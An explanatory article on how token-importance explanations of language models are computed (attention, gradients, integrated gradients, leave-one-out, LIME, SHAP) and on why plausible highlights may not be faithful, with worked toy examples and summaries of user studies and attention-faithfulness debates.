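# Token-importance explanations of language models: why convincing ones can be wrong, and how masking tokens tests them

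## How token-importance explanations are computed

A token-importance explanation gives each word or piece of a word in a text a score meant to show how much it contributed to a language model's output. Software usually displays the scores as highlighting, with a stronger colour on the words that supposedly mattered more. Developers use the highlights to check whether a model relies on sensible evidence. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, and got 94% of unseen messages right. The highlighted words in one message included "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, a pattern that the accuracy figure did not reveal.

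These highlights can look sensible and still be wrong, so researchers test them, mainly by masking the high-scoring words and measuring how the model's performance changes. Several quite different procedures, called importance measures, produce the scores.

### Tokens, classifiers and masks

A language model processes text as tokens. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one is split into several. The model in *RoBERTa* (2019) has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The model looks up a vector of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding, and everything after that is arithmetic on vectors.

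A text classifier assigns a text to one of a few classes, such as positive or negative reviews. Its last layer outputs a logit for each class, a raw score that can be any number, and a fixed function turns the logits into probabilities. With two classes, a single logit z is enough, and the probability of the positive class is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%.

Developers usually build a classifier by starting with a model that has already learned from a large body of unlabelled text (pretraining). They add a small output layer and continue training on labelled examples (fine-tuning). In *BERT* (2018), fine-tuning adjusts all of the pretrained parameters.

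BERT and its successor RoBERTa are masked language models, which learn to fill in blanks during pretraining. According to *Bringing order into the realm of Transformer-based language models* (2023), BERT's pretraining selects 15% of the tokens in a text. It replaces 80% of those with a special mask token, replaces 10% with random tokens, and leaves the rest unchanged. The mask token keeps the position but carries no word. Masks therefore make up about 12% of a pretraining text, while ordinary fine-tuning includes none.

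Generative models, the kind behind chatbots, learn to predict the next token, and they write one token at a time from left to right. *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025) explains that a "causal mask" in these models stops each position from using the text to its right. This mask is unrelated to the mask token, which most generative models are never trained on. Masked models are still used, and *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison called Ettin that matched the two kinds in shape, data order and training recipe. The masked models did better at classification and retrieval, while the generative models did better at generation.

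### Attention weights

Nearly all of these models are transformers, an architecture that relies on attention. To update the vector at one position, the model takes a weighted average over vectors at other positions. The weights are positive and sum to 1:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ is a score the network computes for how relevant token i is at that point. An older kind of classifier, a recurrent network with one attention layer on top, has exactly one such weight per token. Anyone can read those weights as importance scores, with no computation beyond a forward pass (one ordinary run of the model).

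In a transformer, it is less clear how to get token scores from attention weights. The standard BERT has 12 layers, each with several parallel sets of attention weights, called heads. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, point out that there is no single way to turn all of these into a score per token, and they used attention scores only for their recurrent models. AT2, a method included in the comparisons in *Jevidence* (2026), learns a weight for each head by training on how the output changes when random parts of the input are removed. Some layers of current Qwen models, a Chinese open-weight family, use "linear" attention, which has no attention weights to read.

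A more basic objection is that attention weights give an incomplete picture of a token's influence. In a recurrent network with attention, a token can also influence the output through the memory cell and the recurrent state, as Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise concludes that attention in transformers is at best a partial attribution, since a large weight does not show why that token matters for the prediction.

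### A toy sentiment model

The remaining measures are easier to follow on an example small enough to work by hand. Take the sentence "The plot is dull but the acting is superb" and an imaginary classifier that keeps one weight for every word in its vocabulary and adds up the weights of the words present. "Superb" has weight 2.0, "dull" has −1.5 and "acting" has 0.5. The other six tokens have weight 0, and so does the mask token. The logit for "positive review" is

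2.0 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

which corresponds to a probability of 73%. This model is linear: a word adds the same amount whatever stands around it. No serious language model works like that, but here everyone can agree on what each word contributed, so a reasonable importance measure ought to return the weights.

### Scores from gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes as an input changes slightly. Neural-network software computes the gradients for all inputs with one forward pass and one backward pass, so gradient scores take little compute even for long texts.

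To apply the idea to words, write the text as a table x with one row per token and one column per vocabulary word. Each row holds a single 1, in the column of the word that stands there, and zeros elsewhere. If f(x) is the logit, the gradient has a number for every cell of the table, including the cells of words that do not occur. The plain gradient measure collapses each row to its overall size:

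gradient scoreᵢ = ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

The size is usually the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) or the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values). In the toy model, every row of the gradient is the same list of weights for the entire vocabulary, so "superb" and "the" get identical scores. The rows differ in a network where context matters, but their size still measures how sensitive the logit is to a change of word at that position, not what the present word adds.

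Input times gradient comes closer to the latter:

scoreᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

Because the row holds a single 1, the product keeps only the cell of the word that is actually there. The toy scores are 2.0 for "superb", −1.5 for "dull", 0.5 for "acting" and 0 for everything else. (Many implementations multiply the token's embedding by the gradient with respect to that embedding and sum, which comes to the same number.)

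Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, justify multiplying gradients by inputs with an example. Suppose capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the gradients, 1.05 and 10. But if $100,000 is in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000, even though the second has the larger gradient.

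Gradients have a well-known blind spot, which Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate with the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). It climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so input times gradient is 0 as well, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline b, an input that stands for "no information", to the real input:

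IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/k) · Σ ∂f(b + (j/k)(x − b))/∂xᵢ, summing over j = 1 to k

In the flat example, the slope is 1 on half of the path and 0 on the other half, so the average slope is 0.5 and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct. The scores also satisfy completeness, meaning they add up to f(x) − f(b), up to approximation error. On the toy model with an all-zero baseline, the gradient is constant along the path, so averaging doesn't change it. The scores are again 2.0, −1.5 and 0.5, which sum to the full logit of 1.0.

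Integrated gradients requires computing k gradients instead of one. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5% in most cases, and used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. Madsen, Meade and colleagues used k = 50, which required about 50 times as much computation as the plain gradient. Researchers also have to choose a baseline. For text they usually use zeros, but *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) starts from the embedding of the mask token, because its model learned during training to treat that token as an absence of information.

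### Scores from taking tokens out

Leave-one-out dispenses with gradients. It masks or deletes each token in turn and records the change:

scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Removing "superb" lowers the toy logit from 1.0 to −1.0, so its score is 2.0. Removing "dull" raises the logit to 2.5, for a score of −1.5, and removing "acting" lowers it to 0.5, for a score of 0.5. These scores match the two earlier sets. A text of m tokens needs m + 1 forward passes, one for the original and one for each removal, which is practical for a sentence but slow for a long document. *Jevidence* removes whole units of a document rather than single tokens.

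*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) uses a more careful version of removal for generative models. To score a prompt token, it compares the probability of the model's response given the full prompt with the response's average probability when that token is replaced by each token in the vocabulary. The average weights each replacement by the probability the model assigns it in that position. The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second.

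Leave-one-out never removes two tokens together. LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, does. It draws many random subsets of the words in the text, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, with a limit on how many words may get a weight. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where f(z) is the classifier's output on a reduced text z, g(z) is the linear model's guess, and π(z) gives more influence to samples that stay close to the original. The fitted weights are the importance scores. The cost is one forward pass per sample; Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 samples in a timing example. On the toy logit LIME would recover the weights exactly, since a linear model fits a linear model without error. In its original form, however, LIME explains the class probability, and there it can only find the best straight-line approximation.

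SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes its scores from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a payout among players. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty text one at a time and noting how much the output moves when token i arrives. Its score is the average of that movement over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

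The sum runs over all subsets S of the other tokens, and M is the number of tokens. Lundberg and Lee showed that, among additive explanations, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions together. Two of these are that the scores sum to the output and that a token's score never falls when a change to the model increases that token's contribution. The number of subsets makes the exact sum impractical for long texts. The toy sentence has 2⁹ = 512 subsets, and a text of 100 tokens has about 10³⁰. In practice people use Kernel SHAP, which samples subsets and fits a weighted regression much as LIME does, with weights chosen so that the result approaches the Shapley values.

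For a linear model with independent inputs, an input's SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. "Superb" again gets 2.0 when the comparison is with an empty text. It gets 2.0 × (1 − 0.1) = 1.8 when the comparison is with a collection of reviews in which one in ten contains the word. Even on a linear model, then, the agreement depends on using the same point of comparison.

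### Signed and absolute scores

The toy score of "dull" is −1.5 because the word counts against a positive verdict. A signed importance measure keeps the minus sign, while an absolute one reports 1.5. By absolute score, "dull" is the second most important token in the sentence, but by signed score it ranks last, below "the".

Plain gradient norms and attention weights cannot be negative, so they have only an absolute form. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and leave-one-out have both signed and absolute forms. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, complain that most papers do not distinguish the two, and that readers often have to check the code to see which one the researchers used.

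Recent work on current models uses both signed scores and magnitudes. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) uses signed scores, which are positive for tokens that favour the answer HIGH risk and negative for those that favour LOW. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (October 2026) uses magnitudes. It applies input times gradient to two Gemma 4 models and a small Qwen3 model, all processing many items in one prompt, and adds up the token scores within each item to see how importance varies with position. The paper treats the resulting pattern as descriptive evidence, not causal.

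### Why the measures disagree on real models

Three measures returned identical scores for the toy logit. It takes very little to break the agreement. Keep the same model and explain its probability, which is a curved function of the logit, and the scores come out like this (Shapley values and integrated gradients start from an empty text, whose probability is 50%):

| Measure | "superb" | "dull" | "acting" | Sum |
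|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient | 0.39 | −0.29 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.46 | −0.35 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.46 | −0.19 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Shapley values | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.10 | 0.23 |

Removing "dull" alone changes the probability by −0.19, by direct calculation, so the other three figures are wrong as measures of this change. Leave-one-out scores don't account for the whole rise from 50% to 73%, because they sum to 0.38 instead of 0.23. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both sum to 0.23 but give "dull" different scores, so the four methods can't all be correct measures of the same quantity.

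The methods in this table rank the words in the same order, but their rankings can differ when tokens interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one. Shapley values split the credit equally, giving each input one half. Leave-one-out gives each input 1, since removing either brings the output to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, called a preference between the first two methods "somewhat subjective".

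Ancona and colleagues proved a general version of this. They required the scores in any group of features to add up to the change in output when the whole group is removed. Input times gradient, integrated gradients and leave-one-out all meet this requirement for groups of every size only if the model behaves linearly, in which case they give the same scores. Intuitively, one number per token cannot capture that "superb" has a different effect after "truly" than after "hardly". Some text models are nearly linear. Ancona and colleagues found the measures equivalent on a very shallow network for film reviews, where each word contributed independently of its context, but modern language models are far from linear.

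Researchers still use the same formulas on generative models. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) runs integrated gradients, with 50 steps and a zero baseline, on two Phi-3 models to find the prompt tokens that make a model treat a prompt as a test. *Jevidence*, published in November 2026, compares its own method with leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP. With generative models, researchers must also choose which prediction the scores should explain, and which number attached to that prediction, because the model makes a new prediction for every token it writes.

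In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) measured how much token-importance rankings depend on which output value is explained. Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain the logit, log-probability and probability of the same output tokens, on 120 factual questions put to the generative model OLMoE-1B-7B. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens had rank correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order, and the five top-scoring tokens overlapped by 43% to 60%.

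## The difference between a convincing explanation and a faithful one

Integrated gradients, LIME and leave-one-out can highlight different words in the same review, and a developer choosing among them may well keep the highlights that make the most sense. That choice is based on plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) found that many researchers confused the two, or evaluated one without saying which, and warned that this confusion is dangerous.

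### One property without the other

It is easy to produce a plausible explanation that is unrelated to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which a second component, trained on reasons that people wrote, writes a reason for each of a classifier's predictions. Its reasons will resemble human ones, but nothing guarantees that they match the classifier's computation.

An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a newsgroup classifier whose explanation highlighted "Posting" in a message about religion. The highlight looks absurd, but the word reliably marked one class in the training messages, so the classifier could be expected to use it, and the highlight was probably faithful. A reader who judged by appearances would reject the explanation and miss that the classifier needed fixing.

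Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. Suppose the highlighted phrases describe earlier convictions, but the prediction depended on the defendant's neighbourhood. The judge has no reason to be suspicious, and a defence lawyer will argue about the convictions. If the highlights had been nonsense, someone might have questioned them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

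They also invent a system whose explanations help people while being false. It highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when the output is wrong. Suppose the model classifies 100 documents and gets 80 right. A user who always follows the model also gets 80 right, but one who follows it only when the highlights look sensible, and reads the other 20 documents unaided, might judge 15 of those correctly and end up with 95.

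To behave this way, the system would need some signal of when the model is wrong, and all of the benefit comes from that signal. A plain warning next to the doubtful outputs would help just as much, without implying anything about which words mattered. Jacovi and Goldberg argue more generally that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve users' performance, so better performance is not evidence that the explanations are faithful.

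### Why people cannot judge faithfulness by looking

To check a highlight against the model's reasons, readers would already have to know those reasons, in which case they would not need the explanation. Instead, they judge the highlight by comparing it with their own opinion about which words in the text matter. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of explanations measures plausibility and should play no part in evaluating faithfulness.

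They object on the same grounds to benchmarks in which annotators mark the words that justify the correct label and researchers score explanations by their overlap with those marks. Such a benchmark would penalise the highlight on "Posting". It is also of little use when the model is wrong, because the annotators' reasons support a different answer from the model's. (*ICE*, an evaluation of generative models from 2026, found no detectable correlation between overlap with human highlights and results on tests that remove tokens.)

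The argument applies only to judging an explanation by looking at it. Someone who deletes "Posting" from a message and runs the classifier again is experimenting on the model, and the result doesn't depend on what that person finds convincing. An odd highlight can be a good reason to run such an experiment.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's impressions of an explanation follow its correctness when they have no prior opinion to fall back on. The researchers showed 200 people wavy curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether the curve had a peak or a valley at one particular place, and a heatmap was meant to mark that place. There was no real AI, and the researchers had fixed the rule, so they could set exactly how far the heatmap overlapped with the right place. They used overlaps of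 100%, 85%, 70% and 55%, with a separate group of participants for each.

After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more. Average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps, then fell to 62.5%, 54.4% and 52.5% as the heatmaps became less correct. Guessing would give 50%. Yet 40% of the group at 70% correctness and 37% of the group at 55% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of the fully correct group. Ratings declined somewhat as the heatmaps got worse, but averaged over the groups, none of the five ratings had a correlation above 0.24 with accuracy. The study used curves, and with text, readers would also bring their own opinions about the words.

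### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Researchers have often treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and then looked for a counterexample, such as two models that make the same decisions but receive different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves out information that will matter for some inputs. A determined search will therefore find a failure in any method, and calling every method unfaithful doesn't help a developer choose one.

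They propose asking whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, and suggest two ways to measure this. One is to measure faithfulness for a given model and task, since a method might do well on the sentiment of film reviews and badly on question answering. The other is to measure it for particular inputs or groups of similar inputs, so that a user could rely on the explanation of one decision even if the method fails elsewhere. They leave open how to formally define a scale of faithfulness.

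Researchers have since proposed many measures of faithfulness, but these can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases in which two measures rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Its measures include comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted tokens are removed, and sufficiency, which is how well the model keeps its confidence when only those tokens remain.

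A convincing explanation and a faithful one can conflict. For example, a sentiment model might add 2.0 to the logit if a review contains "superb", "excellent" or both, and 1.5 if it contains "moving". A review with all three words then has a logit of 3.5, or a 97% probability of being positive. One explanation highlights only "superb", and another highlights only "moving".

| Highlighted word | Probability after removing it | Probability with only that word left |
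|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 97% | 88% |
| "moving" | 88% | 82% |

Removing "superb" doesn't change the model's prediction because "excellent" is still there, so comprehensiveness ranks "moving" higher. Sufficiency ranks "superb" higher. Both results are correct, but comprehensiveness measures the effect of removing a word, while sufficiency measures how well the word supports the prediction on its own. Anyone who calls one explanation more faithful than another therefore has to name the measure.

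### Accurate highlights, mistaken readers

A highlight can be accurate about the model and still mislead the reader. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) studied classifiers in which a selector picks some words from the text and a predictor receives only those words and outputs a class. Researchers had generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input.

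Their example is a reviewer who found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was disappointed only that it was short. Suppose the model associates "Iran" with negative reviews more strongly than it does "disappointed", and the selector has learned to imitate the words people mark as reasons. The selector in effect classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason, so it sends "disappointed" to the predictor, which outputs "negative". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the output positive. The user sees only "disappointed" and concludes that the model made an innocent mistake about a negative word.

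Readers can misunderstand a model's highlighted tokens because they interpret them as they would a person's highlighting, either as a summary made before a decision or as evidence for a decision already made. Jacovi and Goldberg call this habit of reading human intentions into a process social attribution, a term from social science. An explanation is socially misaligned when the process that readers attribute to the model differs from the real one.

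They also checked whether the selected words could carry information in ways no reader would expect. They trained a separate classifier to predict the class from only the pattern of highlighted positions. On IMDB film reviews, its accuracy was 54% and 69% for two selector systems, where chance is 50%. On news articles with four classes, its accuracy was 35% to 42% for three systems, where chance is 25%. They point out that the predictors could have used this pattern, but that the results don't prove they did.

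In the film example, the pressure to look plausible caused the problem, and more plausible highlights would not solve it. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue, because users want to understand a decision, while a system optimised for plausibility is designed to persuade them. They instead propose letting the model make its decision from the full text first, and only then looking for words that lead to the same decision on their own. A reader can then safely take the highlighted words as supporting evidence, though not as a complete list of what influenced the model.

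Readers also misread ordinary coloured highlights. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences each and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The colour intensities were random so that the results would not depend on any particular importance measure. Colour was the only information participants had about the model, and it had by far the largest effect on their ratings. But ratings also rose with word length, up to about eight characters, and were higher for strongly positive or negative words. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would matter, even though the AI had "coded it as red".

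A follow-up by Schuff and colleagues with 60 new participants used real scores from integrated gradients. Word length still distorted the ratings, but the effect of sentiment did not reappear. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced several of the distortions, including word length, with SHAP scores on Wikipedia sentences. In the follow-up, showing the scores as bars instead of coloured boxes removed the influence of word length, so better graphics can evidently correct some of these errors. The participant who discounted the full stop had a different problem, because the colour was visible but didn't fit that person's idea of a reason.

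### What explanations do to people's decisions

People usually hope that an explanation will help them see when to follow an AI and when to overrule it. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* with 1,626 people, using beer reviews, book reviews and multiple-choice logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). For the reviews, they chose a RoBERTa classifier with LIME highlights for its plausibility, because human judges had ranked its explanations highest. They selected 50 reviews from each dataset so that the model was right on 84%, about as often as people were. Roughly 100 participants in each condition saw the model's recommendation and confidence, and in some conditions they also saw an explanation.

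On beer reviews, people working alone got 82% right. They got 89% with the model's recommendation and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added, a difference that was not statistically significant. The nearly equal averages combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer led people to follow the model's recommendation more often, which made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. (The LSAT explanations were sentences written by the researchers, not highlights.) Book reviews were an exception. When the model was wrong on these, people with highlights did 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's errors on the book reviews were easy for humans to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

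They also tried replacing LIME's phrases with ones a person had selected. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for LIME's, but their decisions were not significantly more accurate.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the review data and calculated that most of the explanations could add almost nothing to what participants were able to work out without them. The lack of a gain in accuracy may therefore be due to the easy task, and may not generalise to harder ones. The extra agreement with wrong recommendations is harder to dismiss, because the explanations changed what people did even though they had so little to add.

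Explanations can mislead experts too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use explanation tools on a model that predicted people's incomes from census data. The researchers had prepared six common problems for them to find. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made predicted income spike at 38. Four of the 11 noticed this problem. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

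One data scientist looked at the spike in the chart for age and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." This participant was using a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so the chart was faithful: it displayed the model's own curve for age. The spike was the kind of defect that explanations are supposed to expose, but the data scientist took it as a fact about the world. In a follow-up survey, a respondent who saw ordinary SHAP charts approved of the model's treatment of widowed people, reasoning that they are more likely to inherit.

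The sample of eleven people was small, and the data were tables rather than texts. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 23 data scientists and found that experts used such tools more cautiously than novices, who were driven by curiosity.

A larger study of professional work had similar results to Bansal's. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who judged cases with or without one of eight variants of Shapley values. No variant made decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made the reviewers more confident. Standard faithfulness scores also did not predict which explanations people would find clear. This is expected if clarity and faithfulness are separate properties, and it means a developer who selects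 explanations by user feedback is not selecting for faithfulness.

The same concern applies when language models write explanations of their own answers. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, cites studies in which people often found such explanations persuasive even though the answer was wrong.

### When a plausible explanation is enough

Many users don't care about a model's internals and just want help with a decision. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) designed explanations for these users in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. They interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations in those terms, such as experiential detail and the reviewer's intent. In a comparison with 166 participants, these explanations did better than word highlights on understandability, satisfaction, perceived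 trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

These are ratings, and an explanation made from users' own criteria will sound right to them whether or not the classifier used anything similar. Studies that measure decisions provide better evidence. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered LSAT questions with help from an AI. Those who saw only its prediction agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and recovered from 27.5% of its wrong ones. With explanations written by a language model, the figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Bansal and colleagues had hoped to find improvement on both measures but did not. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors, even with explanations. *Show me the evidence* (2026) found that explanations in a fact-checking task did not increase reliance on wrong advice when they pointed to relevant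 parts of the evidence.

Users can check all of these explanations without knowing anything about the model. They can judge whether an argument about a logic puzzle is valid regardless of who or what produced it, and a fact-checker can read the cited passage. Some participants in Bansal and colleagues' study used the highlights simply to skim reviews faster. For purposes like these, an explanation points users to something in the text or the task, and it can do that well without being faithful.

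An explanation needs to be faithful when someone uses it to draw a conclusion about the model. A defendant disputing a prediction and a developer fixing an error both need to know what the prediction depended on. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the developer using highlights to find out whether the model relied on the wrong part of the text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. These faults need different fixes, and an unfaithful highlight can lead the developer to choose the wrong one. Even a user who trusts a prediction more because the highlighted words seem relevant is making an inference about the model, and that inference fails if the model didn't use those words.

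Faithful explanations are most needed when the model has learned something nobody suspects. Bansal and colleagues cite a medical model whose explanations showed that a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors found this implausible, which led them to discover that the model had learned a spurious correlation. A method that favoured explanations the doctors found convincing would have tended to leave asthma out.

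## Tests of faithfulness that do not mask the input

Nobody can look up the true reasons for a language model's prediction, so a test of faithfulness checks an explanation for a property that a faithful one should have, instead of comparing it with those reasons. The result is only as reliable as the assumption that this property indicates faithfulness.

### Agreement between methods

If two different methods highlight the same words, it is tempting to conclude that both are right, because the match would otherwise be an odd coincidence. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, applied this reasoning to attention weights. They trained recurrent networks with a single attention layer on twelve tasks, including sentiment, medical records and question answering. For each text they compared the attention weights with leave-one-out scores and with the absolute value of input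 times gradient. Their measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which looks at every pair of tokens:

τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in opposite order) / all pairs

On IMDB film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.44, which means the two ranked roughly 72% of token pairs in the same order, compared with 50% expected for unrelated scores. The average τ between attention and leave-one-out was 0.34. Across all the tasks, attention's average correlation with gradients ranged from −0.02 to 0.49. Gradients and leave-one-out correlated more strongly with each other than either did with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Attention correlated well with gradients (0.50 to 0.79) only when Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a much simpler model that processes each word without its context.

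Attention and the other measures differ, but we can't tell from these numbers which of them is wrong. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that they could not treat gradients or leave-one-out as the truth, and that how strong a correlation "should" be is subjective. In 2021, Madsen and colleagues went further and argued that neither a high nor a low correlation tells us about faithfulness, because nobody has established that the comparison method is faithful.

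A more recent experiment, on features inside a model rather than input tokens, shows how little agreement can prove. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) studied the small generative model GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. They trained a classifier to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and scored 116 of the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient. They then increased each of the 116 inside GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

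The three methods agreed with one another, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and none predicted the direction of the effects.

Part of the gap arises because the scores explain the added classifier, while the effects come from GPT-2 itself. Xie and Al-Moubayed also tried a linear classifier, on which the three formulas coincide, as they did on the toy sentiment model. The methods then agreed perfectly and their scores described the classifier exactly, but the scores' correlation with the effects in GPT-2 was still only 0.26. The study therefore shows that methods can agree completely for algebraic reasons while their agreement reveals little about the language model. It doesn't prove that SHAP misdescribes the function it is applied to.

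### Alternative attention weights

Jain and Wallace's second, more famous argument was that if attention weights explain a prediction, moving the attention to other words should change the prediction. They shuffled the attention weights for each text 100 times in trained models, keeping everything else fixed. In many cases the output hardly changed, even when the original weights had been concentrated on a few words.

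They also searched for the most different weights that would give the same output. In simplified form, the search was:

maximise JSD(α̃, α) subject to |ŷ(α̃) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

Here α is the original set of weights, α̃ the alternative, and ŷ the predicted probability. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical weights and at most about 0.69, when the two sets have no token in common. For a large share of texts, the search found alternative weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In one negative review, the original attention was mostly on "waste", and the alternative was mostly on "was". The predicted probability of a positive review was 1% with either set of weights.

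It is not hard to see why such alternatives exist. In a two-class model of this kind, the logit is a weighted average,

z = Σ αᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is the logit the model would output if all the attention were on position i. Suppose vᵢ is −4.6 at both "waste" and "was", which is possible because a recurrent network's vector for one word also carries information from other words. Attention on either word then gives a probability of 1%. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens. The 179 weights must sum to 1 and produce one particular logit, which leaves 177 directions in which they can vary without any effect on the prediction.

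However, when a model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention changed the output, probably because a few words in the record were decisive.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but not this second argument. The trained model computes its attention weights with a component that was trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had bypassed that component and chosen new weights separately for each text, so they had not shown that any model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention provides one explanation, not necessarily the only one.

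They first checked whether the models needed attention at all by forcing all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell by less than 0.01. Shuffling attention on such a dataset is bound to look harmless, because the model hardly needs it. On the diabetes records, F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706, so the weights did matter there.

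Next they trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while using different attention, by minimising

difference in predictions − λ × difference in attention

with λ setting how much the second term counts. This gave less extreme alternatives than the text-by-text search. Madsen and colleagues later summarised the outcome as showing that attention cannot change much without hurting performance, but the full results are more mixed. On IMDB, one such model reached a divergence of 0.615 with an F1 score of 0.905, compared with 0.902 for the original. On diabetes, a similar divergence (0.646) reduced F1 from 0.775 to 0.690. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves conceded that most of their curves support the view that attention is easy to manipulate, though they thought Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how easy.

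Their last experiment gave the attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDB this network scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with the imitation model's. The original weights evidently mark informative words. The alternatives are usually much worse at this, though on one dataset, about anaemia, they were just as good. But a word can be informative for the second network even if the first did not rely on it, so this is weak evidence of faithfulness.

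It is also unclear what a successful imitation would prove. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such arguments assume that two models making the same predictions must reason in the same way. Without that assumption, the second model may work differently from the first, and each set of weights could be faithful to its own model.

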